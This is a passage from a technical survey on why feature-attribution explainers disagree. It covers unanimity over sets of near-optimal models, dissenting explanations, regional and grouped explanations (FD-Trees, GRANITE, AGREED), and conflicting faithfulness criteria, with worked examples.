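Two features with positive scores are comparable exactly when the range of the difference between their scores doesn't cross zero.

The formula also shows why correlated features are hard to compare. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and an input where both equal 1. The half-width of the range for the difference between their scores is √(ε − L̂) · √(2/(1 − r)). The second factor is 1.4 when r is 0 and 10 when r is 0.98. As r approaches 1, the range grows without limit, consistent with the example of 2x₁ and 2x₂. Laberge and colleagues kept only one feature from each pair with a correlation above 0.55 in their house price study, so an analyst who keeps correlated features will probably get fewer arrows than appear in that study's diagrams.

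One method for random forests trains 1,000 decision trees and considers every forest made of at least m of them. A feature's lowest possible score in any of these forests is the average of its m lowest scores in single trees, so it can be found by sorting the trees by score. The method uses the smallest m that guarantees an acceptable error. On census data, allowing an error rate of up to 17 per cent, about three points above the best, gave m = 798. The explanations then contained 54 per cent of the statements that an explanation of a single model would have contained.

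### What unanimity leaves out

The choice of the tolerance ε matters a great deal, because raising it admits more models and can only remove statements. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of surviving statements against ε and pick a point where the curve flattens, so that raising ε slightly would change little. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right value.

They give two reasons for letting one model in 1,000 rule out a statement. The first is that this model is as good as the others by the chosen standard. The second is that requiring anything less than unanimity makes the diagram hard to read. If 90 per cent of models rank A above B and 90 per cent rank B above C, as few as 80 per cent may rank A above C. With a 90 per cent threshold, the diagram could then lack an arrow that any reader would infer from the other two. The second reason is sound, but the first depends on ε, because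 a model just inside that limit can rule out a statement by itself, while one just outside has no effect.

The omission of a feature is also easy to misread. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to the risk scores that COMPAS gave to defendants in Florida, and compared a 22-year-old Black man who had a score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man who had a score of 3. In the best model, race helped to explain the gap. In some other models, whose loss was at most 2 per cent higher, race had the opposite sign, so the rule drops it. Age kept its sign and remained the most important feature in all the models within that limit. This shows that the gap can be explained without race, but it doesn't show that COMPAS ignored race. Laberge and colleagues stress that COMPAS uses 137 factors, while their models use seven.

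They are less careful about a woman in the census data whose predicted chance of a high income was very low. They suggest that a company could argue in court that there was no chance any of its models relied on gender, because every forest gave her gender a score near zero. But the forests all draw on the same 1,000 trees. In the March 2026 study, sex was consistently among the top three features for logistic regression on the same dataset. A forest can also use marital status and relationship, which reveal a lot about gender, without using the gender column.

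*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models had more similar explanations, those explanations tended to be closer to the process that generated the data. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.79, so agreement between models is at best a useful hint about that process.

### Unanimity among explainers

The same rule can apply to several explainers of one model. On the three-feature function, the scores from Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients are all positive, so every feature passes the test of signs. Integrated Gradients ranks x₃ above x₁ and the other two rank it below, so that pair is incomparable. The pair x₂ and x₃ is also incomparable, because only Gradient×Input ranks x₂ higher. All three agree on only one ordering, x₁ above x₂.

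Borda and Kemeny–Young would also keep that statement, but they would order the disputed pairs too. The unanimity rule more accurately shows what the three lists have in common. But because the removal test scores x₁ and x₂ equally, the surviving statement means only that x₁ is at least as important as x₂, and a reader who sees an arrow will probably think x₁ is strictly more important.

The rule is less justified for explainers than for models, because a model is included in the set for predicting well, which anyone can check against the data, whereas an explainer is included because the analyst chose it. Unanimity also cannot reveal an error that all the explainers share. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that, in general, unanimity looks the same to the user whether the advisers are all right or all wrong. If three independent advisers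 are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are all right with probability 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.027, so a unanimous answer is right about 93 per cent of the time. If the three are copies of one another, it is right only 70 per cent of the time. Gradient and Gradient×Input fall somewhere between these cases because they use the same derivatives.

### Showing people the dissent

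Averaging and unanimity both hide the differences between models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should highlight those differences, which can help a developer choose between models with similar predictions. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) extend the idea to people who use a model's advice. A dissenting explanation explains a second model that makes a different prediction, and they compare it to hearing the other side in court.

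They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same predictions from a linear model, 8 of which were wrong. The participants were divided at random into four groups of about 45:

- The first group saw only the prediction.
- The second also saw the review with the words that supported the prediction highlighted. LIME chose the words.
- The third saw all of this, plus the opposite prediction of a neural network with its own supporting words.
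- The fourth saw the linear model's words both for and against its prediction.

The main measure was overreliance, the share of the 8 wrong predictions that a person followed. It was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with a single supporting one (p < 0.001). Overreliance with a dissenting explanation was also lower than in the fourth group (p = 0.009), which suggests that a second model's opposing explanation has an effect that extra highlighting does not.

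Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues count this as a success, because people relied less on wrong predictions without doing worse overall. But there were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction always produced a correct answer and rejecting a right one always produced an error. If accuracy stayed level, people rejected one extra right prediction for every extra wrong one, which means they became more sceptical of the model but no better at telling when it was wrong.

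A later comparison with 45 people who had no help from a model supports this reading. They were right 61 per cent of the time, not significantly different from any of the other groups. Their answers agreed with the model's only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.115 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On these reviews, a single explanation raised kappa to 0.34, and a dissenting explanation brought it back to about the unaided level.

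The team picked the reviews from the 10 per cent of test reviews on which the two models disagreed. The linear model was right on only 60 per cent of those chosen, against 87 per cent of reviews in general, so following the model was no better than relying on one's own judgement. With a more accurate model, the same loss of trust could lower people's accuracy.

If no existing model disagrees with a prediction, a developer can train one that does. Reingold and colleagues did this by adding the review being classified to the training data with the opposite label. With 320 other training reviews, the new linear model reversed the prediction 91 per cent of the time and was still 84 per cent accurate. Because developers can train a disagreeing model for almost any prediction, its existence is weak evidence that the original prediction is wrong.

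Other experiments suggest that the effect of dissent depends on how good the alternative is. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw why an AI system preferred its suggestion to an alternative followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw a one-sided explanation. The researchers suspect this happened because the alternative was even worse whenever the suggestion was wrong. In the hotel study, the alternative was always right when the model was wrong.

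In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and specifications. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement was not evidence that it was right. People who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more often, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. One remedy the researchers propose is to tell users what a disagreement implies about the system's reliability, which a developer would first have to measure.

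## Regrouping features or splitting the data until methods agree

When several explainers give conflicting attributions for a single model, a common cause is *interaction* between features, meaning that the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another. Explainers can divide this joint effect differently even when the rest of their attributions match. Some researchers therefore try to remove the interaction instead of combining the conflicting attributions. They either merge the interacting features into one group or explain the model separately on parts of the data where the interaction is weak. Neither approach changes the model, so a bank could use either one to explain a decision it has already made, which it can't do with consensus training.

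### One joint effect, several ways to divide it

We can write a model's output as the sum of a constant, a part for each feature alone, and a part for each combination of features. In the three-feature function with an all-zero baseline, x₃ contributes 2.5 by itself, while x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 together but nothing separately.

Many explainers give a feature its own part plus a fixed share of every joint part it belongs to. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) lists three such shares. The share is 0 if the explainer adds each feature to the baseline by itself, 1 if it removes each feature from the full input, and 1/|S| for the Shapley value, where |S| is the number of features in the joint part. The score of x₁ is therefore 0, 3 or 1.5. Integrated Gradients follows a different rule.

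If we treat x₁ and x₂ as one group, there is nothing left to divide:

| Method | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Group of x₁ and x₂, then x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to the baseline | (0, 0, 2.5) | (3, 2.5) |
| Shapley value | (1.5, 1.5, 2.5) | (3, 2.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 1, 2.5) | (3, 2.5) |
| Removing from the input | (3, 3, 2.5) | (3, 2.5) |
| Gradient×Input | (6, 3, 2.5) | (9, 2.5) |

The rows for adding and removing come from setting both features in the group at once, so the two removal scores of 3 become a single score of 3 rather than summing to 6.

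Gradient×Input still differs because the function is curved. Along the line from zero to the input, the product grows with the cube of the distance, so its slope at the end is three times its average slope. The 9 correctly describes the effect of small changes. If x₁ and x₂ both shrink by one per cent, the output falls by 0.089, which is about one per cent of 9 rather than of 3. The other four methods describe the change over the whole distance from the baseline. Regrouping can't remove this difference, which would also appear with a function of one feature, such as x².

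### Splitting the data into regions

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, look for parts of the data where features hardly interact. They compare partial dependence, SHAP and a version of permutation importance. Partial dependence is the average output when one feature keeps its value and the others take values from reference data. Their version of permutation importance measures how much the output changes, on average, when one feature takes values from the reference data. When the features in a set S interact, partial dependence gives each of them none of the interaction's effect, SHAP gives each a share of 1/|S|, and permutation importance gives each the whole effect. The team proves that the three methods agree if the model has no interactions, so if they disagree when using the same reference data, the model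 has interactions.

Their simplest example is a model that returns feature *a* when feature *s* is at least zero, and feature *b* otherwise. All features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The importance of *s* over the whole dataset is 0 under partial dependence, 0.04 under SHAP and 0.17 under permutation importance, where it ties with *a* and *b* for first place. But if we split the data at *s* = 0, the model returns *a* on one side and *b* on the other, and the three methods agree on each side.

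The procedure, called an FD-Tree (for functional decomposition), needs only the model and a sample of data:

1. Take a sample of data points (600 in the experiments). Run the model on every mixture that takes one feature from one point and the rest from another.
2. Use these outputs to measure interaction, for example as the squared distance between the partial dependence and permutation scores.
3. Try cutting the data in two at different values of the features that interact most, and keep the cut that leaves the least interaction within the two parts.
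4. Repeat within each part. Three rounds give up to eight regions.
5. Explain each prediction using only reference data from its own region.

The team fitted 540 FD-Trees to random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six datasets. They measured disagreement as the squared distance between two lists of scores, which also falls when all the scores get smaller, as they do when the reference data resemble the input. Even random cuts reduced disagreement. The team therefore also compared FD-Trees with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output, which shrink the scores as much as possible. The ordinary trees gave the smallest scores, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more, which is good evidence that they remove some real interaction. The team did not measure whether the methods also agreed more on rankings or top features.

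In a model of hourly bike rentals, permutation importance ranked the working-day feature second, SHAP ranked it fourth and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for this dataset first separated working days from non-working days. The regional explanations then showed rentals peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

In a model of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, a late payment in August raised the predicted risk for clients who had paid on time in September but lowered it for those who had paid late. An average over all clients would obscure this difference. But a region that reduces disagreement can still mean little to a reader. The next split separated clients with a positive August bill from those whose bill was zero or negative, and Laberge and colleagues admit they don't know why a bill would be negative or how that relates to late payment.

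Splitting the data into regions did not always remove the conflict. In a model of a robot arm with eight joints, explainers still disagreed about the importance of one joint in some of the eight regions. In a model of bank marketing, partial dependence still matched SHAP poorly in two regions, and the team suggests that it may be safer not to explain those regions.

### What changes when the reference data change

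The fifth step of the procedure changes the group to which a person is compared. A score computed on the whole dataset is relative to everyone, whereas a regional score is relative to others in the same region. On American census data, the random forests' trees all split married from unmarried people first. An older married person then has a negative score for age and an older unmarried person a positive one, each relative to people of the same marital status. Because the global and regional lists have different baselines, a difference between them is not a contradiction under the protocol for checking conflicts.

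The scores can also jump at the border between regions. Suppose a feature has values spread evenly from 0 to 1, its own effect on the output equals its value, and the tree cuts at 0.5 because the feature also interacts with another. If we ignore the interaction, a person just below the cut gets a score of about +0.25 and a person just above gets about −0.25, because the averages in the two regions are 0.25 and 0.75. The model treats these two people almost identically, so explanations near the border are unstable even when the explainers agree. Laberge and colleagues warn readers not to mistake these jumps for jumps in the model, but two applicants comparing their letters could not tell this from the letters.

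The scores may not show the importance of the feature that defines the regions. In the model with the switch, *s* has an importance of zero on both sides of the cut, although it determines which of the other two features the model uses. A reader therefore needs the description of the regions as well as the scores. A bank that sent only the scores could leave out the most important fact about the model.

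### Dependence between features

Explainers can conflict even when a model has no interactions, if its features are correlated. An example in *GRANITE* includes the model u + 2v, where u is −1 or 1 equally often and v varies around u with a variance of 1. When v is 1, an explainer that draws u from all the data gives v a score of 2, while one that draws u from the values likely to occur with v = 1 gives it 2.76, because u is more likely to be 1 when v is high. SHAP permits these two ways of treating absent features.

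GRANITE can also split the data to reduce this kind of conflict. The user supplies a model and a sample of data, and chooses two explanations to reconcile, which may differ in how they treat interactions or dependence. The algorithm works much like an FD-Tree. It tries up to 40 intervals per feature, keeps at least 20 data points in each region, and afterwards undoes any split that reduced disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

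In the example, splitting the data by the value of u makes the two explainers agree, since u no longer varies within a region. Both now give v = 1 a score of 0 where u is 1 and a score of 4 where u is −1, whereas the original scores were 2 and 2.76. They agree because both now compare v with its average in a smaller region, and we can't tell from their agreement which of the original scores was better.

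The table shows the remaining disagreement, as a percentage of the original, for a gradient-boosted model of the bike rentals. Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on separate test data.

| Pair of explanations | Cause of conflict | One round of cuts | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and curves for individual data points | Interaction | 30 | 12 | 4 |
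| Permutation importance and the value of a feature by itself | Interaction | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Partial dependence and a version that respects dependence | Dependence | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Permutation importance and a version that respects dependence | Dependence | 26 | 6 | 3 |

Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. The falls are large, but the table doesn't compare them with those from random cuts or ordinary decision trees, so it is unclear how much of each fall comes from smaller scores. These experiments reduced one cause of conflict at a time. Herbinger and colleagues say the method could handle both causes together, but that full agreement might take many cuts.

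Splitting the data also removes some informative conflicts. Permutation importance again ranked the working-day feature second, while the version that respects dependence gave it no importance. The first result shows that the model relies on the feature. The second shows that it could do without it, because the day of the week and the holiday feature together determine whether a day is a working day. Within the regions, both methods score the feature at zero, so a reader who saw only those scores would learn neither fact.

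*GRANITE* describes interactions and dependence as the only sources of disagreement because, by its definition, two explanations disagree only if they differ in how they fill in absent features or share joint effects. This definition excludes the conflict between Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients over a curved function.

### Merging features that interact

Splitting the data works best when a model's behaviour changes abruptly, as Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge, but the product x₁²x₂ changes smoothly. If the two features are independent and x₂ is uniformly distributed, splitting its range into k equal parts reduces the mean squared interaction to 1/k² of its original size. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take ten regions, whereas putting both features in one group removes it completely.

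Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, choose the groups automatically. The website Paper Notes, in a summary that shares the paper's title, describes the steps of their algorithm, AGREED:

1. Start with every feature in its own group or, for a picture, with small square patches.
2. Score each group twice, once by adding it to the baseline and once by removing it from the input. Without interactions between groups, the two scores are equal.
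3. Take the group with the largest gap between its scores and merge it with the group it interacts with most. In a picture, only neighbouring patches can merge.
4. Repeat until the total gap is below a threshold or the number of groups reaches a set limit.

On the three-feature function, adding features gives attributions of (0, 0, 2.5) and removing them gives (3, 3, 2.5). The gap is 3 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃. The algorithm picks x₁ or x₂, finds that it interacts only with the other, merges the two, and stops because no gap remains. It outputs the grouping, and the user can then apply any of the explainers to it.

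Laberge and Ahmad prove that if no interactions remain between groups, a single explanation is optimal under all the faithfulness metrics they cover. In the three-feature function, for example, removing the group of x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 3, removing x₃ lowers it by 2.5, and removing both lowers it by 5.5. The scores (3, 2.5) predict all three drops exactly, so their infidelity is zero no matter how often a metric tests each removal. Three separate scores could not do this, because removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 3, so the scores of x₁ and x₂ would each have to be 3 and also add up to 3.

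This is a stronger result than agreement alone because it compares the scores with the model's behaviour. However, it covers only tests that remove whole groups. The grouped explanation doesn't describe what happens when x₁ changes and x₂ stays fixed.

Putting all three features in one group also satisfies the condition easily, but the result is useless. Every method that accounts for the whole distance from the baseline gives the group a score of 5.5, so these methods agree perfectly and infidelity is zero, but the explanation gives no information about any individual feature. Lower disagreement after merging is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found good groups. Comparing different groupings of the same coarseness is more informative. According to Paper Notes, AGREED had less disagreement and lower infidelity on three image classifiers than fixed grids or a standard segmentation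 method at the same average patch size. On artificial data with known groups, AGREED and two of the methods it was compared with recovered the correct groups.

Grouping features works badly on the model with the switch. Because *s* interacts with both *a* and *b*, removing the interactions means putting all three in one group, which leaves a single score. Splitting the data once gives a much clearer explanation. An analyst therefore has to check which kind of interaction a model contains before choosing between grouping features and splitting the data into regions.

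### Reading the result

Both approaches give the reader more to interpret. An FD-Tree needs a separate ranking for each region, and Laberge and colleagues regard the extra effort as necessary. For the robot arm, Herbinger and colleagues had eight regions and eight features, which meant 64 curves. They cut the regions to four by leaving interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and removing only those among three or more. The reader has to study pairs of joints together, and in two of the four regions the explanations still disagreed strongly about one pair.

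Some features form natural groups. Latitude and longitude interact strongly in models of California house prices, and together they specify a location. In a study of diabetes progression, Herbinger and colleagues grouped ten measurements by hand into demographics, body metrics and laboratory results. Body metrics were slightly more important over the whole dataset, but laboratory results mattered most for people with a low body mass index. An algorithm that merges interacting features won't necessarily produce groups that a doctor would recognise.

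Laberge and Ahmad ask in one of their conference slides how to interpret the contribution of a group. A reader can't tell from the score of 3 for x₁ and x₂ that the whole contribution disappears if either feature is zero. An analyst can plot the output against two features, as Herbinger and colleagues do for hour and temperature in the bike model, but that gets difficult with three features and impractical with ten. If a bank told a refused applicant that income and existing debt had together counted most against them, the applicant would still not know whether to earn more or borrow less.

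## Does agreement make an explanation more faithful?

Averaging, voting, consensus training and regrouping can all reduce disagreement between explanations, but anyone relying on an explanation also needs it to describe the model accurately. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy if the explainers' errors are independent and they all estimate the same quantity, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

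### The case for trusting agreement

Suppose a model uses ten features, one of which matters most for a given prediction. Two explainers each select that feature 60 per cent of the time and otherwise select one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, they both select the right feature with probability 0.36 and the same wrong one with probability 0.4²/9, or about 0.018. When they agree, they are therefore right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for either one alone.

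Averaging benefits in the same way. If J explainers have errors that are right on average, each with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r, the error of their average has variance

σ²(r + (1 − r)/J)

Averaging ten explainers cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.1σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.55σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. That is slightly worse than averaging two independent explainers, and adding more explainers with the same correlation can never bring the variance below 0.5σ².

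Independence is most plausible when an analyst builds it in. When features are correlated, a model may settle arbitrarily on one of them, so *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) trains many models independently and averages their SHAP scores to cancel out the arbitrary choices. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if the models settle on each feature in the group equally often, the features tie instead of being ranked arbitrarily. Both conditions for trusting agreement roughly hold here, since the models are separate and the explainer is always the same. But like any average over models, the tie may not hold for the one model in use.

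Agreement and correctness can also coincide for a single model. In the *OpenXAI* benchmark (2022), Gradient and Integrated Gradients both ranked a logistic regression's features exactly as its coefficients do, on 1,000 test cases. This must be the average-gradient version of Integrated Gradients, as in PEAR. That version always matches Gradient on a linear model, so its agreement adds no evidence. The methods' perfect score also depends on what counts as the truth. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues take the true score in the same kind of model to be the coefficient times the feature's value, which can rank the features differently.

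### Explainers that go wrong together

The two explainers in the first example might still err independently, but both pick the same decoy feature whenever they err. They would then agree on the wrong feature with probability 0.16, and the feature they agree on would be right only 69 per cent of the time. If they also erred on the same predictions, we would learn nothing from their agreement.

Real explainers probably lie between these cases. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared explainers of text classifiers. On an LSTM that judged film reviews, Integrated Gradients had Kendall correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 with GradSHAP, which is built on it, but only 0.65 and 0.50 with LIME. The paper's averages exclude pairs such as Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, whose similar algorithms inflate the agreement. The remaining pairs averaged 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11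 for DistilBERT.

Neely and colleagues also object to researchers using agreement as proof of quality. One of their examples is a study of conicity, the loss term that keeps a network's hidden states apart. The study found that training with this term raised the correlation between attention weights and Integrated Gradients, and Neely and colleagues say it presents this rise as evidence of faithfulness. Their objection matters because Jukić and colleagues suggest that low faithfulness and low agreement share a cause. If researchers measure faithfulness by agreement, the two will rise and fall together whatever the cause.

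LIME and SHAP share a weakness, although they look more independent. Patel points out that both query the model on inputs that may never occur in practice, because KernelSHAP combines one person's data with another's and LIME varies the features separately. Earlier work that Patel cites shows that an adversary can exploit this to make both methods produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model. An auditor who was reassured by their agreement would then miss the bias.

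Further evidence that LIME can hide differences between models comes from *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which compared the top features of equally accurate models on two datasets. SHAP gave different top features in 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons and LIME in almost none. On a wine-quality dataset, LIME gave all 27 models the same top feature for practically every test input. The paper concludes that these models mirror the features' true importance. They may, but SHAP's results for the same models suggest that some of the agreement comes from LIME.

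### Unanimous explanations of a watermark

The best way to find out whether explainers agree for the right reason is to control which features in the data help the prediction. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used 9,600 photographs to train networks to tell cats from dogs, and varied which photographs had a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, which made it a useful clue, while in another half of each had it, which made it useless. A third version had no watermarks.

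The networks learned to use the watermark when it helped tell cats from dogs. The team measured performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two classes. Networks trained with the useful watermark scored 0.92 on test photographs where the watermark followed the same pattern, but 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 on both test sets.

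The team then applied five explainers to every test photograph, with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by that of the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. This held for all five explainers and all three kinds of training. The table shows what percentage of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. The last column shows how the watermark changed the ratio in a later experiment that reversed the colour coding.

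| Explainer | Watermark present or absent | Watermark useful or useless in training | Effect with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | Raised it |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | Lowered it or no clear change |
| GradSHAP | 63 | 2 | Lowered it |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | Lowered it |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | Raised it |

(The last two are versions of Layerwise Relevance Propagation, and Deconvolution also works backwards through the network's layers.) An edge-detection filter and raw pixel brightness gave similar results without using a network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the explainers mainly respond to salience, or how much part of a picture stands out.

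In the reversed coding, 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures were unchanged and the networks classified them about as well as before, but the explainers no longer agreed. Their formulas may explain why. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, and Sarpong and Commey note that LRP-ε equals Gradient×Input on ReLU networks without bias terms. A watermark brightens the pixels, which moves their values away from zero in the ordinary coding and towards zero in the reversed one. If the baseline is zero, several of the five explainers share a factor that increases with brightness in the ordinary coding, which would explain much of their original agreement.

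Much of this may show only that the explanations were poor guides to the task, not that they were unfaithful to the networks. A network can respond to a feature that carries no information about the answer. For example, it may use the watermark's pixels to cancel the watermark's effect on the animal underneath. The scores of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had one. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, so a faithful explanation would have to give it some importance.

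There is also indirect evidence of unfaithfulness. The networks that learned the clue behave differently from those trained without one, and one would expect this difference to explain more than 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in faithful scores. But the analysis discarded the signs of the scores, so it could not show whether the watermark counted as evidence for a dog. It also related the scores to the training data rather than to each network's response. The team had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so a more direct test would check whether the scores follow the change in output between the two versions.

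The study used one type of network and the explainers' default settings. A companion experiment with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles had similar results. Every explainer except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

### Planted answers and what they are answers to

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) used small artificial datasets for which the correct attributions were known. In some of them, the label is the exclusive-or of two features, so both are necessary and each should get half the credit. Overall, five of the six explainers they tested, including three versions of SHAP, gave the first feature too much credit relative to the second, so a vote among the explainers would have repeated the error.

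An explainer that favoured the first feature may not have been wrong about the model, though. On one of these datasets, the random forest was only 85 per cent accurate, and its built-in importance measure gave 0.69 to the first feature and 0.31 to the second. In other datasets, the label depends on the first feature alone, and the planted score for the second equals its correlation with the first. When that correlation was 0.9, the decision tree did not use the second feature, so a faithful explanation of the tree would give that feature zero, but the planted score is 0.9.

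Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this confusion by defining the truth as what influences the model, even if the model has learned something false. They remove one component of an artificial input at a time and take the drop in the model's output as that component's true importance. Because they generate the inputs themselves, they can remove a component without leaving traces that might affect the result. They tested nine explainers on images, tables and time series and found significant limitations. However, their definition stipulates how to treat joint effects. For the three-feature function, it sets the true importances at (3, 3, 2.5), so the Shapley value counts as wrong.

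Tests like these mostly score single explainers, not aggregates. The closest to a planted test of consensus comes from Barr and colleagues. One measure they examined gives the best score to the explanation with the smallest average distance from all the others. They took correct explanations of a logistic regression and made them steadily less faithful by shuffling a growing share of them among the cases. The measure barely distinguished intact explanations from half-shuffled ones. Barr and colleagues also warn that if most of the candidates are poor, the best-scoring one will probably be poor too.

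### A compromise between different questions

The other condition for trusting agreement is that the explainers estimate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues argue that people who grade explainers by agreement assume a single ideal ranking that every good method should approach. The researchers doubt that such a ranking exists. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so many rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together signal a contradiction between two sentences, it is hard to say which word matters more. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) makes the same objection and adds that explanations can be similar even when their rankings hardly correlate.

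The condition often fails for commonly used explainers. On the three-feature function, for example, Gradient gives each feature's rate of change, while the Shapley value divides the total change among the features. Their average, (3.75, 1.25, 2.5), is neither a set of rates nor a division of the total change.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Even if the aggregate scores well on a test of faithfulness, that result depends on the test, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows. The paper compares infidelity with two criteria that use only an explanation's top features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only those features remain, and a low value is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, and a high value is better.

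Their example model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations on all three criteria, using the top two features and, for infidelity, removing one feature at a time.

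| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output. The criteria conflict because feature 1 makes a large difference when the other three features are present but little when only feature 2 is present. Explanation A is exactly right about the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features barely raise the output when only those two are present.

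Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ mainly in the altered input, since one removes the top features and the other keeps only them. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can use the same altered inputs but test the scores for different properties. The team rewrites eight criteria in this form. They argue that the criteria differ because a list of scores can be interpreted as a prediction of each change's effect, a ranking of the features or a selection of a set of features. People have to decide which interpretation they need before they can test it.

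Some of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. Barr and colleagues tested a criterion that perturbs the top k features and gives a higher score when the output changes more. On a spam dataset, the criterion's choice of best explanation changed twice as k grew. With one kind of noise, it ranked random numbers above a real explanation. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such errors, but better measurement would not remove the conflict in their example, where every number is exact.

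In *DocXEval*, several criteria correlated strongly, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, but infidelity and monotonicity apparently matched none of the others. Agreement among criteria needs the same scrutiny as agreement among explainers, because most of the criteria that agreed share the method of altering features and measuring the effect on the output. Even small changes to this method can affect how explainers rank. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found significant inconsistencies between rankings from removing the most relevant features first and rankings from removing the least relevant first.

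### What "provably better" means

Decker and colleagues describe their optimised averages as provably better, but the proof applies only to one measure at a time, or a weighted sum of measures, and to the perturbations the analyst has chosen. If an analyst combined A, B and C to minimise infidelity, A would get all the weight, even though it ranks last on the other two criteria. The theorem would still hold, but someone who needed a sufficient set of features would get the worst of the three.

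Gains on one measure can carry over to another. Weights that Decker and colleagues fitted to infidelity also produced the best faithfulness correlation on all five networks they tested, for example 0.37 on DeiT compared with 0.31 for the best single method. This is less surprising given that both measures blurred randomly selected pixels and differed only in scoring. The gain did not carry over to the test that removed the top-scoring pixels, where Guided Backpropagation did better.

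### The reasons on a refusal letter

The choice of criterion has practical consequences in US lending. A creditor that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. The interpretation does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

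Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure based on Shapley values. It groups related features into factors, divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, and ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies that ranking.

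In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The table shows the Shapley scores, the scores from two other methods, and the average of all three.

| Method | Credit history | Utilisation | Late payments | Inquiries |
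|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each factor to the reference profile | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Replacing each factor in the application | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

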